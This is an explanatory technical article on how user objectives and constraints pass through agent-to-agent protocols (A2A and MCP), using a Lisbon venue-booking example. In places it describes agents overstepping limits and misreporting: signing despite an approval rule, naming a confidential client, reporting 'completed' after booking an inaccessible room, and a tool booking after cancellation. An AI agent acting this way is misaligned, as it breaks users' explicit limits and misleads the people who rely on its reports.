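# Structured task objects in agent-to-agent protocols as carriers of objectives

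## Delegated tasks, typed fields and the parts of an objective

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that works out the steps towards a goal and uses outside tools to carry them out. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining agentic AI*, stresses that an agent receives a goal rather than an instruction and keeps working without a person approving each action. An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent. When it does so over a shared protocol, the two agents keep a task object, a record of the delegated work with an identifier, a state, a history and outputs. The best-known such protocol is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025.

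A2A has fixed fields for a task's progress, such as whether the work has started, is waiting for something or has ended, but none for the user's objective. Unless the parties agree on extra fields, what the user wants and what the agents must not do while pursuing it go in the message content, often as plain prose.

### One request, several agents

Take a constructed example. A user writes to an AI assistant:

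> Find a venue in Lisbon for a two-day workshop for 40 people on 12 and 13 March 2027. It must cost at most 6,000 euros in total and have step-free access. Choose one near the station if that costs no more than 10% extra. Don't sign anything before I approve it, and don't name the client. Some of the guests use wheelchairs.

The assistant acts here as an orchestrator, an agent that splits a user's request and delegates the pieces. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, describe the orchestrator as the agent that the user deals with directly, and give ChatGPT as an example. The orchestrator might check the user's calendar itself and leave the venue search to an agent run by a Portuguese events company. For the venue search, the orchestrator is the delegating agent (A2A calls it the "client") and the events company's agent is the receiving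 agent (the "server" or "remote agent"). A handoff is whatever the orchestrator passes to the receiving agent so that it can do the work. A handoff in ordinary prose, like an email between colleagues, is a free-text handoff.

The chain can be longer. In a travel booking that Kochar and colleagues sketch, an orchestrator delegates a trip to a travel agent, which passes the user's name and dates on to a hotel agent. The user typically knows only the first agent in the chain. In the Lisbon case, the agent that writes to a venue's sales desk may therefore be one the user has never heard of, and it has only the information that earlier agents passed on.

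### Protocols, typed fields and the shared record

A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages, so that programs from different makers can work together. Researchers were already designing message languages for software agents in the 1990s, before language models. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the machinery that developers build around models, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe today's agent protocols as explicit, machine-readable contracts. They consider coordination brittle when it relies on prompts alone, with one agent writing to another in no agreed form. This is the reviewers' judgement rather than a measurement, but it is the usual argument for protocols.

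Much of the contract consists of typed fields, which are named slots whose designers fix in advance what kind of value each may hold. The schema defines all the typed fields in a message and what each may contain. An `attendees` field might accept only a whole number, and a `start_date` field only a date. A program can then reject "about forty" as a value for `attendees` without knowing anything about workshops. In a free-text handoff, "about forty" is passed on unchecked, and the receiving model decides how to interpret it.

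Without a common protocol, agents from different makers need separate software for each pair. Engineers in supply chain and finance repeatedly found that two agents built on different frameworks could not hand off work until somebody wrote integration code for that pair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Ten agents that all work with one another make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. With a common protocol, each maker writes one interface. Eon, a cloud data company, adopted A2A for three of its specialist agents rather than write a contract for each, as one of its engineers recounts in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*.

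Delegated work also needs a record, because a connection only moves messages. A2A's designers assumed that the other agent is opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the delegating agent sees none of the other's tools, memory, model or plan. It has the other agent's published description of itself, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through. The work may also run for hours or days. If the Lisbon search is still going the next morning, the orchestrator must be able to ask about that specific search, find out whether it has stalled waiting for an answer, and collect the quotes when they come in. Agents from two companies have only the record for this, whereas two agents inside one company's system could use a shared memory.

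Google left the objective out of the typed fields deliberately, or at least in keeping with the protocol's aims. The first design principle in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) is that agents should collaborate in their "natural, unstructured modalities" and not be limited to being a "tool". Unlike a tool, which takes a fixed set of arguments, an agent that can read a paragraph about wheelchairs and train stations can take on requests that nobody foresaw when they wrote the schema. However, no program can check that paragraph as it would check a date.

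### A2A's history and actual use

Google released A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners, presenting it as a complement to Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how agents connect to tools and data. On 23 June the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it had taken over A2A, which more than 100 companies then supported. IBM had launched a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a month before A2A appeared. On 29 August Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, announced that ACP would merge into A2A. IBM joined A2A's steering committee, which already included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out on 12 March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which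 also houses MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

The A2A project's own figure counts the organisations that support the protocol, some of which may not run it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the number at more than 150 in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation repeated that figure in August.

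In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the use of A2A and MCP at 22 companies: the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies and the makers of two further popular chatbots. Five used A2A in their own products, while 16 used MCP. The A2A count rises to 12 if it includes companies whose models work with the protocol through a partner's platform or a third-party package, though the evidence for three of those was minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported the count in the trade press in November as "only 5 of 22 AI firms".

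That phrase is a little unfair to A2A. Four of the 22 had no public agent product, and an audit of public documentation will miss what a bank or a shipping firm runs between its own systems, where the Linux Foundation says much of the adoption is. Some large deployments are publicly known. Huawei, for instance, has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant in its operating system, to hand long-running jobs to agents inside apps. The big cloud platforms can all host A2A agents. But Dougherty (2026), a developer who likes the protocol and builds tools for it, wrote at the end of September in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that it "continues to have low usage" and that the most advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. One developer's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the audit better than the number of supporters does. A2A has no real competitor,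 since it was the only agent-to-agent protocol in the audit that more than one company used, but most of the delegation it was designed for has yet to happen.

### The parts of the Lisbon request

Besides the goal, an objective includes the constraints, the preferences, the test of success and the purpose, and these serve different functions in the Lisbon request.

| Part | In the Lisbon request | Its force |
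|---|---|---|
| Goal | A venue for a two-day workshop | The thing to find |
| Hard constraints | In Lisbon; 12 and 13 March 2027; room for 40; at most 6,000 euros in total; step-free access | Missing any one rules a venue out |
| Preference with its trade-off | Near the station, for up to 10% extra | Decides between venues that pass; rules none out |
| Approval rule | No signature before the user approves | Blocks one action until a person has decided |
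| Confidentiality rule | No mention of the client's name | Limits what any agent may write to outsiders |
| Test of success | Not stated; presumably an offer that meets every hard constraint and awaits the user's decision | Settles when the work is done |
| Purpose | Some guests use wheelchairs | Guides choices that the other parts leave open |

A constraint is a condition that the work must not break, so the approval and confidentiality rules are constraints too. They apply to the agents' conduct rather than the venue, so nobody can tell from the finished booking whether an agent followed them. If an agent finds the ideal room but mentions the client to three hotels along the way, it has failed the user, even though the quote it brings back will look fine.

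If the cheapest venue that meets all the hard constraints costs 5,000 euros, the preference allows up to 5,500 for a venue near the station. If the cheapest one costs 5,700, the extra 10% would allow 6,270, but the cap limits the price to 6,000. An agent that received the preference without the cap would use 6,270 as the limit. The user also didn't say what the 10% is a percentage of (the cheapest acceptable venue is the natural reading) or which of Lisbon's several stations they meant. Somebody has to settle these points by asking the user or guessing.

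The purpose is useful even when "step-free access" is already among the constraints. A hotel might have a ramp at the front door, but its only accessible toilet might be two floors up with no lift. Its sales desk might honestly say that it has step-free access. An agent that knows why the user asked has reason to ask about the toilet too.

### Faithful transmission and valid syntax

The transmission of an objective is *faithful* when each part of the objective reaches the acting agent, keeps its original force, and governs what the agent does. A handoff can fail any of these three conditions.

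Part of an objective may not arrive. Kochar and colleagues built a prototype in which an agent researches a phone across eight technology publishers and attaches the user's privacy preference to every call. If any link in the chain drops the preference, no publisher further down can respect it. Similarly, an orchestrator might leave out the confidentiality rule because the first receiving agent only searches listings. The agent that later writes to the hotels would then have no rule to follow.

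A part of the objective may also become looser or stricter when it is passed on. "At most 6,000 euros" can become "a budget of around 6,000", and "must have step-free access" can become "ideally accessible". The wish to be near the station can also become a requirement, so that the agent rejects the best venue on the list. These errors are harder to spot than an omission because every topic in the request is still there.

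Finally, a part of an objective may arrive intact and have no effect. In the same prototype, the publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the user's queries, but the model provider's software, which relayed every call, kept almost the same log as before. Kochar and colleagues conclude that, in general, neither a forwarded preference nor an acknowledgement of it "can establish compliance". They wrote the prototype themselves, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does. In the Lisbon user's case, the same failure would occur if an agent received the approval rule and signed the contract anyway.

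Valid syntax is a much weaker property. A message is valid when it has every field that the schema requires and each field holds a permitted kind of value, which software can check instantly. If the schema has a field `max_price` for a number and a field `currency` for a three-letter code, and the orchestrator fills in 6000 and EUR, the message is valid. It is still valid if the receiving agent reads the figure as a price per day and looks for venues at 12,000 euros, or if the orchestrator mistakenly enters 60000. A required field for the approval rule would expose an orchestrator that left it empty, but not one that filled it in wrongly. An email that repeats the user's request word for word satisfies no schema but may be entirely faithful.

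In the April 2026 announcement, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, called A2A "the syntactic layer" of agent communication and said that richer semantics were still to come, while the Linux Foundation credited it with "a common semantic model". Both descriptions are accurate, but for different terms. The specification defines what "completed" and "canceled" mean for a task, so any two A2A agents can interpret them the same way. It doesn't define "step-free", "near" or "approved", so a receiving agent can send a valid report that the Lisbon task is completed after reserving a room up a flight of stairs.

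## Opening a task: where the objective is written

An A2A delegation begins when the orchestrator reads the receiving agent's *agent card*, before the two agents exchange any message. The card is a file in JSON, a common text format for named values, in which a provider describes its agent. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every receiving agent to have one. Most tools look for it first at a fixed path on the agent's own domain, according to Ghumare, though an orchestrator may also find it in a registry. In the Lisbon example, the card for the events company's agent would give the agent's name and version, the addresses where it accepts requests, how to log in, the media types it can read and produce, and a list of skills.

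### What a skill declares

A skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags, and may also have example prompts and its own list of media types. It has no field for the information a request must contain, so the events company can't declare in a checkable form that it needs dates and a headcount. It can only mention this in the description, and the model on the other side may not act on it. Ghumare considers the example prompts "closer to product copy than to documentation", since an orchestrator reads the skills to decide whether to send the agent any work.

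The specification's sample card, for a fictional route planner, gives an orchestrator little information about how to phrase a request. One skill has an example prompt in JSON, with an `origin`, a `destination` and a list of `preferences` that includes `avoid_ferries`. An orchestrator can guess that the agent can avoid ferries, but not whether it would recognize `avoid_tolls` or `no_tolls`. The card's other skill, which draws maps, accepts only JSON, yet both of its example prompts are English sentences. To use that skill, an orchestrator would have to invent the keys or read the provider's documentation, which a card may link to.

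### The Lisbon request as text and as data

After choosing an agent, the orchestrator sends it a request containing a message. The message needs an identifier, a role and at least one *part*. Each part holds exactly one of four kinds of content: `text`, `raw` (the bytes of a file), `url` (a link to a file) or `data` (any JSON value). For example, the orchestrator could write the request in a `text` part and attach a seating plan in a `raw` part.

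If the orchestrator forwards the user's words in a text part, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "lisbon-text",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Find a venue in Lisbon for a two-day workshop for 40 people on 12 and 13 March 2027. It must cost at most 6,000 euros in total and have step-free access. Choose one near the station if that costs no more than 10% extra. Don't sign anything before I approve it, and don't name the client. Some of the guests use wheelchairs."
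      }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "acceptedOutputModes": ["application/json"]
  }
}
```

With a data part, the orchestrator has to break the request into keys and values first:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "lisbon-data",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "data": {
          "request": "find_venue",
          "event": "workshop",
          "city": "Lisbon",
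          "dates": ["2027-03-12", "2027-03-13"],
          "attendees": 40,
          "max_total_price": 6000,
          "currency": "EUR",
          "step_free_access": true,
          "near_station_max_extra_percent": 10,
          "approval_before_signing": "end_user",
          "may_name_client": false,
          "purpose": "Some of the guests use wheelchairs."
        },
        "mediaType": "application/json"
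      }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "acceptedOutputModes": ["application/json"]
  }
}
```

A2A software accepts both messages. It checks that the message has its identifier, role and parts, that each part has exactly one kind of content, and that the receiving agent supports the media type. It doesn't interpret the text or the data. If the orchestrator wrote 60000 for `max_total_price` or "about forty" for `attendees`, or omitted `step_free_access`, the second message would still be valid. A part that contains only `"data": null` is also valid. The protocol does limit the values of its own fields. In one of the specification's sample errors, a server rejects a request to list 150 tasks per page because the maximum is 100. It has no comparable rule for values inside the data, so a request for a workshop with -40 guests would be valid too.

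`ROLE_USER` marks a message from the delegating agent to the receiving agent and doesn't identify the person who wants the workshop. In the text version, the user's "before I approve it" therefore arrives in a message from the orchestrator. A receiving agent could reasonably take "I" to mean the orchestrator and sign as soon as the orchestrator replied "go ahead". The data version is clearer because it names `end_user` as the approver, although A2A doesn't define `end_user`.

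One practical advantage of the data part is that a program at the events company can compare `max_total_price` with a quote without asking a model, provided that it knows the key. But the card doesn't list any keys, so the program might look for `budget` and find nothing. *Structured Data Schema Interaction* (Zhou and Peng, 2026) proposes to close this gap by complementing A2A with predefined schemas of keys and values, each with an explicit description. Zhou and Peng expect less ambiguity, fewer tokens and faster replies. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet's main standards body, and is not part of A2A.

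If an orchestrator sends both a text version and a data version in one message, the receiving agent has to decide which to follow when they differ. For example, the text part might give a cap of 6,000 euros and the data part a cap of 60,000. A2A has no rule about which one prevails.

The orchestrator also can't just add a field of its own. If it put a `deadline` next to `parts`, the request would go through but the deadline would have no effect, because the specification advises implementations to ignore fields they don't recognise. This lets older software read newer messages. Additional keys belong in `metadata`, a free-form map that exists separately on the request, the message and each part. Two companies can agree on its contents through an extension. If they don't, one orchestrator may put the price cap in the message's metadata while another puts it in the part's, and a receiving agent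 has no reason to look in either.

Even the choice of skill has no typed field. The agent's card might list one skill for finding venues and another for booking caterers, but neither the request nor the message has a field for a skill's identifier, so the receiving agent works out from the content which one the orchestrator meant. This is slightly odd, because the specification suggests that a server may grant or refuse access according to the skill requested.

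### What a client can specify about the result

The `acceptedOutputModes` field, which appears in both versions of the Lisbon request, is almost the only typed field in A2A that describes the wanted result. It lists the media types that the orchestrator can accept, here JSON. Under the specification, the receiving agent "should" use this list to tailor its output, which means that doing so is recommended but the agent can decline for a good reason.

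One worked example goes a little further: a client asks for a list of open IT tickets and includes a small schema in the metadata of its text part. The schema specifies a list of objects, each with a `ticketNumber` and a `description`. The agent's answer has both keys, but it is returned as a string of JSON inside a text part rather than as a data part. Other agents are not required to look for a schema in the metadata. In the Lisbon case, the orchestrator could use the same method to request quotes with a numeric `total_price`. It could then read the quotes reliably, but the schema would not rule out a 9,000-euro quote for a venue up two flights of stairs.

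### A direct reply or a new task

The receiving agent decides how to handle the request. It may answer a simple one with a message, without creating a task. For example, "Does your hall in Alfama have a ramp?" might get a one-line reply, with no identifier or state for the orchestrator to look up later. Ghumare warns developers to treat such a message as a complete answer, because nothing further will come.

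For longer work, the receiving agent creates a task and generates its identifier. The orchestrator can't propose an identifier for a new task, and it has no field to require that the agent create a task. If its message includes a `taskId` that doesn't match an existing task, the server returns an error.

The agent may also ask a question before it creates a task. For the Lisbon search, the obvious question is which station the user meant. The orchestrator's answer would then be part of the objective but would predate the task.

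### The six fields of a task

The task that comes back has six fields. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for Google's own implementation, has the same six.

| Field | Contents | What it could hold of the Lisbon objective |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | The identifier that the receiving agent generated | Nothing |
| `contextId` | An identifier that groups related tasks and messages | Nothing |
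| `status` | The current state, with an optional message and a time | Perhaps a question about the objective |
| `artifacts` | The outputs | Whatever the quotes happen to mention |
| `history` | Messages from the interaction | The request itself, if the receiving agent keeps it |
| `metadata` | Any other keys and values | Whatever the two companies agree to put there |

Only `id` and `status` are mandatory. None of the six fields is reserved for a goal, constraint, deadline, budget, priority or test of success. The only timestamp in the table shows when the server recorded the current status, so software reading the typed fields can find out when the Lisbon search last changed state but not when the user needs the answer.

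This limits how anyone can search a large number of tasks. Suppose the user's company has 300 delegated tasks open with the same provider. Its software can list those that are still working, belong to one conversation or have changed since yesterday, because the operation for listing tasks has filters for these. It can't list the tasks with a cap below 10,000 euros, or those in which nobody may sign without approval. To find them, somebody would have to read the messages or keep a separate database.

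In A2A, the delegating agent can't edit a task's fields after the task is created. The protocol has operations for sending messages, for reading, listing and cancelling tasks, and for subscribing to updates, but none for editing. The receiving agent writes the whole record, so the delegating agent can only send another message and rely on the receiving agent to act on it.

A2A has lacked a field for a task's goal from the start. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from the protocol's first months, had no such field, though it defined a task as the entire interaction around "a specific goal or request". The 1.0 text drops that phrase and calls a task the "core unit of action".

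### An incomplete history

Since the objective is in a message, it is most likely to enter the record through the `history` field. But under the specification, the receiving agent decides which messages to store there. It may leave out passing remarks about progress, for example, and messages exchanged before the task existed. The answer to "which station?" is one of these earlier messages. On a strict reading, so is the original request, because the receiving agent creates the task in response to it. The sample server that Ghumare reproduces builds each new task from the incoming message, so many agents probably keep the request in practice. But a client must not rely on the history being complete unless the two parties have separately agreed that it will be.

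Parts of the objective may also be missing from the history that a client retrieves. When the orchestrator requests a task, it can set `historyLength` to get only the most recent messages. If the Lisbon search has produced twelve messages and the orchestrator asks for ten, it doesn't get the two oldest, which are the most likely to contain the price cap and the approval rule. The server may also apply a lower limit of its own. If the orchestrator sets no limit, the server returns its default number of messages, which may not be the full history.

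In the specification's first worked example, a client asks about today's weather and gets back a completed task with two identifiers, a state and a weather report. The task has no history, so anyone who saw only this object would have to infer the question from the answer. That is easy with a weather report, but nobody could tell from a list of three Lisbon hotels and their prices whether 6,000 euros had been a ceiling or a target, or whether the user had asked for step-free access.

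A later task may also depend on an earlier one. Suppose the user asks for hotel rooms for the same 40 people, and the orchestrator sends this request with the `contextId` of the venue search. The specification recommends that agents draw on the shared context, and a good agent would apply the earlier wheelchair requirement to the rooms. But the agent may also delete old contexts under its own policy. The need for accessible rooms would then appear nowhere in the second task, and the orchestrator would have no sign that the agent had deleted it.

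A delegating agent is safest when it keeps its own copy of every message it sends and repeats the constraints in each new request. An auditor who later compares the two companies' records may find two versions of the delegation, both compliant with A2A.

### Opaque execution

A2A's designers kept the record this minimal largely because of *opaque execution*, the principle that an agent need not show its partners how it works. The specification lists it among the protocol's five guiding principles, and Ghumare traces A2A's basic objects to it. The events company can switch to another model or rewrite its private price list without telling its clients. Any two agents can share a record of an identifier, a state and an output, because both sides can observe these whatever happens inside the agent.

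This is a good reason to leave the receiving agent's plan out of the task, but a weaker reason to leave out the objective, which the delegating agent has to disclose anyway. Earlier research on software agents had already separated the two. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the message languages of the 1990s and early 2000s defined a message by what its sender believed and intended. To "tell" an agent something was to try to make the agent believe it. Critics objected that nobody can inspect the beliefs of another organisation's agent. Many later designs relied instead on commitments, which the parties create, delegate and discharge where both can see them. "Find a venue for at most 6,000 euros" could be such a commitment. The events company could accept it, and a program could record it, without exposing how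 the company's agent works.

A better argument for A2A's design is that the protocol has to carry tasks as varied as venue searches, code reviews and insurance claims. A schema of objectives that covered all of them would be either enormous or nearly empty.

The drawback of this openness is that the orchestrator can't see how the other agent has understood the request. A2A has no field in which a receiving agent restates the objective before it starts. If the agent misreads the cap as 6,000 euros per day, the task still goes to "working", just as it would after a correct reading. The orchestrator could ask in a message, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

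### MCP's tasks and their typed arguments

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, starts from a narrower kind of request. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* documents the files that providers upload to Google's registry of agents and tools, and it includes both formats. An A2A skill has only descriptive fields. An MCP tool has a name, a description and an `inputSchema`, which lists the arguments that the tool expects and the kind of value that each may hold. The events company might offer its venue search as this tool:

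```json
{
  "name": "find_venue",
  "description": "Finds venues for meetings in Portugal.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "attendees": { "type": "integer" },
      "max_total_price_eur": { "type": "number" },
      "step_free_access": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "attendees", "max_total_price_eur"]
  }
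}
```

The schema lets a program reject a call with "about forty" in `attendees`, or one without a price cap, before any model reads it. It also gives the orchestrator a name for each item. But the events company chose the fields, and it didn't think to include an approval rule or a ban on naming the client. The orchestrator could add a key for each, since schemas of this type allow extra keys unless the author forbids them, but the tool would have no code to act on the new keys.

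A call like this used to keep the caller waiting until the tool had finished. The *Tasks* extension in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026 lets the server (the program that offers the tool) return a task immediately and do the work in the background. The client declares in each request that it can handle tasks, and the server alone decides whether to create one. So far this works only for tool calls. In an experimental version from November 2025, the client first decided whether to ask for a task when it made the call.

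*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) shows the exchange with a small demonstration tool that writes reports. Its schema requires two strings, `topic` and `tone`. The client calls the tool with "The Future of AI" and "formal" and receives a task identifier, the status "working", a lifetime of five minutes and a suggested polling interval of one second. It then repeatedly asks for the status until the task finishes, which takes about 30 seconds in the demonstration, and the last reply contains the report. The description of `tone` reads "formal or casual", but its type is string, so a call with "sarcastic" would be valid. A program checks only the constraints encoded in the schema, which could have restricted `tone` to those two values but doesn't.

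An MCP task contains no more of the objective than an A2A task does. Its basic fields are an identifier, a status, an optional status message, two timestamps, a lifetime and an optional polling interval. The server adds a result, an error or a question when there is one. The task has no history and doesn't repeat the arguments of the original call. The typed objective is in the call that opens the task, so the client has to keep its own record of the request. It should also store the task identifier, because the July version removed the operation for listing tasks.

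If the server needs more information, it changes the status to "input_required" and includes its questions in the next reply to a poll. A question can also have a schema, so the events company's server could ask for the station and accept only one of three names. In a similar example in the A2A specification, a client asks an agent to book a flight, the agent asks for the origin and destination, and the client answers "From San Francisco to New York", all as text. The typed exchange is more rigid because the client can use `tasks/update` only to answer questions the server has asked. If the Lisbon user lowers the cap to 5,000 euros halfway through, the client has no standard way to pass this on and would have to cancel the task and call the tool again.

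The server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task but doesn't have to stop, and the task may still end as "completed". This is rather serious for the approval rule, because the tool may still make a booking after the server acknowledges the client's request to cancel it. MCP also counts a task as completed when the tool runs but reports that it couldn't do the job, because the call itself went through. MCP reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol exchange.

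### One workflow built on both protocols

In July 2026, Predoaia and colleagues at the University of York tested whether developers who already use MCP for tools also need A2A, by building the same system on each protocol. In both versions, an orchestrator passes a user's description of some subject, such as a library with its books and authors, to an agent that writes a formal data model of it. A second agent checks the model's syntax, and a third compares its meaning with the description. If either finds a fault, the orchestrator sends the feedback to the first agent, which tries again. They ran both systems on 30 prompts, 20 of them fairly complex.

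| Measure | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination mechanism in use | 4 | 10 |
| Steps in one delegation | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements met, out of seven | 5 | 6 |

The A2A version needed 51% more code. Delegating a task over MCP took only opening a connection and calling a tool, while the A2A version involved discovery, task creation, sending the message, state changes, delivery of the outputs and completion. Both protocols only partly met the observability requirement, because neither has an identifier that links all the subtasks to the overall job. They differed on one of the seven requirements. A2A supports multi-turn conversations, while MCP, in the team's assessment, did not.

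The evidence for that one difference is weak. None of the agents in the experiment asked for clarification, so Predoaia and colleagues judged this requirement by reading the specifications. They last consulted their online sources on 25 July, three days before the new MCP specification, and didn't test the Tasks extension, which has a mechanism for clarification requests. The figures on code and steps are better supported, but they come from one team and one small workflow. The team calls the work an experience report and gives no success rates or running times.

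The experiment also provides little evidence on whether typed arguments carry an objective better than prose. In the MCP version, the orchestrator passed the user's prompt as a parameter to the other agent's tool. The parameter was typed, but it held the same free text that an A2A message would have carried. When a developer wraps an agent as a tool this way, the schema can confirm that a request is present but can't check its content.

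The retry loop raises a further problem because the published pseudocode and the accompanying text describe it differently. In the pseudocode, the orchestrator replaces the prompt with a refined version after every failed check, and the agent that checks the meaning then compares the model with the refined prompt. In the text, that agent receives the user's original description. The difference could decide whether a model passes, since a refined prompt may have drifted from what the user asked for, but a task's typed fields would look the same in both cases.

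## Following, correcting, cancelling and accepting a task

The orchestrator follows the Lisbon search mainly through the task's state, a single typed value in the `status` field. A2A 1.0 has nine states, which Ghumare groups as active, interrupted, terminal and unspecified. An interrupted task is waiting for somebody outside the receiving agent. A terminal task has ended and accepts no further messages.

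| Group | State | What the orchestrator learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | `SUBMITTED` | The agent has acknowledged the task | Whether it accepts the user's conditions |
| Active | `WORKING` | The agent is processing the task | How it has understood the request |
| Interrupted | `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more input | Whether it has understood the parts it didn't ask about |
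| Interrupted | `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs authentication or permission | What a permission would cover |
| Terminal | `COMPLETED` | The agent reports success | Whether the result meets the constraints |
| Terminal | `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | Whether one of the constraints was the obstacle |
| Terminal | `CANCELED` | The task ended before completion | What the agent had already done |
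| Terminal | `REJECTED` | The agent has decided not to do the task | Which part of the request it objected to |
| Unspecified | `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | Everything else |

The agent can explain any of these in a message attached to the status, but only as ordinary message content.

### Outcomes that fit more than one state

Suppose no venue in Lisbon meets all the hard constraints. One agent might report the search as completed because it looked everywhere and returned an accurate empty list, while another might report it as failed because it has no venue to offer. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets an agent reject a task it has already started if it determines that it can't proceed. All three choices are defensible, but an orchestrator that automatically retries failed tasks would repeat a search that had already given the right answer.

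The user's approval rule has no state of its own either. An agent that has found a venue and needs the user's consent could choose "input required", because it is waiting for an answer. It could also choose "auth required", which the specification defines as a need for authentication and which Ghumare also applies to human approval. If the orchestrator is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request to that agent. The change of state doesn't authorise anything by itself. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, the specification explicitly leaves open what a resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. It is therefore unclear whether the user's approval of a hall at 4,800 euros also covers the same hall at 4,950.

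### Stalled tasks and late identifiers

A2A's states describe the task, not the health of the agent running it. If the events company's server crashes during the search, the last recorded state may still be "working". *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate protocol for this problem. Each agent regularly sends a small signal, called a heartbeat, to a status server. The server marks the agent as unreachable if the heartbeats stop and as stalled if they continue without progress. ASP also adds five task states to A2A's: queued, awaiting approval, delegated, retrying and timed out. The Lisbon orchestrator would know from "delegated" that part of the search was now with another agent. The proposal, a first draft from October 2026, deliberately excludes the content of the agents' messages. An ASP dashboard could therefore show that a task was awaiting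 approval, but not the task's price cap.

A task can also wait indefinitely. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) converts the 1.0 specification into a formal model of 37 states and 76 transitions, covering the whole interaction from discovery to the end of a task. It reports 11 weaknesses, confirmed by manual review, that remain even when every party follows all the rules. One is that interrupted states have no timeout. If the agent asks which station the user meant and nobody answers, the task could still be open after the workshop has taken place.

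Unless the orchestrator sets `returnImmediately` to true, its request doesn't return until the task ends or is interrupted. Ghumare blames this default for calls that time out during slow jobs. The default also delays the task's identifier, which the orchestrator needs to correct or cancel the search. To intervene during a two-hour blocking call, the orchestrator would have to look for the task using the list operation.

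When the request returns immediately, the orchestrator has the task's identifier from the start. It can then check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates (streaming), or register a web address where the agent sends updates (push notifications).

### Questions about an unclear goal

The "input required" state lets the receiving agent ask about an unclear objective in the middle of a task. For the Lisbon search, the agent would set this state and ask in the status message, "Which station should the venue be near?" The orchestrator answers with a new message that has the same `taskId` and `contextId`, and the agent continues. They can repeat this as often as needed. The agent must reject a message whose `taskId` and `contextId` don't belong together, which prevents some mix-ups between conversations.

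This only works if the agent notices that something is unclear. An agent that assumes the user meant Oriente station has no reason to ask, and A2A doesn't require agents to ask before they guess.

The orchestrator might forward the question to the user, or it might choose Oriente itself because a train ticket in the user's calendar lists that station. In both cases the answer arrives as a message with the role `ROLE_USER`, so the events company can't tell whether a person chose the station.

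An orchestrator that loses its streaming connection and reconnects may miss some status messages, and the specification warns clients not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the agent's question is still part of the current status, the orchestrator can retrieve it by fetching the task, but an earlier remark such as "I'm assuming that the price includes catering" may be gone.

### A lower price cap halfway through

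Suppose the search has been running for two hours when the user's budget falls from 6,000 to 5,000 euros. The orchestrator can send another message to the running task:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "lisbon-new-cap",
    "taskId": "task-venue-1",
    "contextId": "ctx-workshop",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "The budget has changed. The venue must now cost at most 5,000 euros in total."
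      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Under the specification, an agent "may" accept further messages while a task is open, so the events company's agent doesn't have to accept them. If it does, the task's history may now contain two price caps. A2A has no core field that marks one instruction as replacing another, and a message has no version number or timestamp of its own. Apart from the wording, only the order of the messages in the history indicates that 5,000 is the newer figure.

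The wording is enough here, since any competent model will interpret "has changed" and "now" correctly. A correction in a data part is more ambiguous. If the orchestrator sends only `{"max_total_price": 5000}`, a program at the events company could treat it as an update to one key or as the complete new request. If the program treats it as the complete request, it will drop the step-free requirement and the approval rule. If it merges the keys, it will keep both, but the orchestrator can't remove a constraint by leaving it out of a later message. A2A doesn't specify either reading, so the companies have to agree on one.

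A lower cap also affects parts of the objective that the correction doesn't mention. If the cheapest acceptable venue costs 4,700 euros, the preference for a place near the station allowed up to 5,170 under the old cap, but the new cap limits this to 5,000. An agent that worked out the 5,170 limit earlier and has a hall at 5,100 on its shortlist has to notice that the hall no longer qualifies. If it sent the old cap to other agents, it also has to correct each of them separately.

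Retries can even restore an old instruction. Suppose the user lowers the cap to 5,000 and then raises it to 5,500. If the orchestrator never gets a reply to the message about 5,000, its software may resend that message after the one about 5,500. The agent could recognise the repeated `messageId` and ignore the message, but the specification makes this optional.

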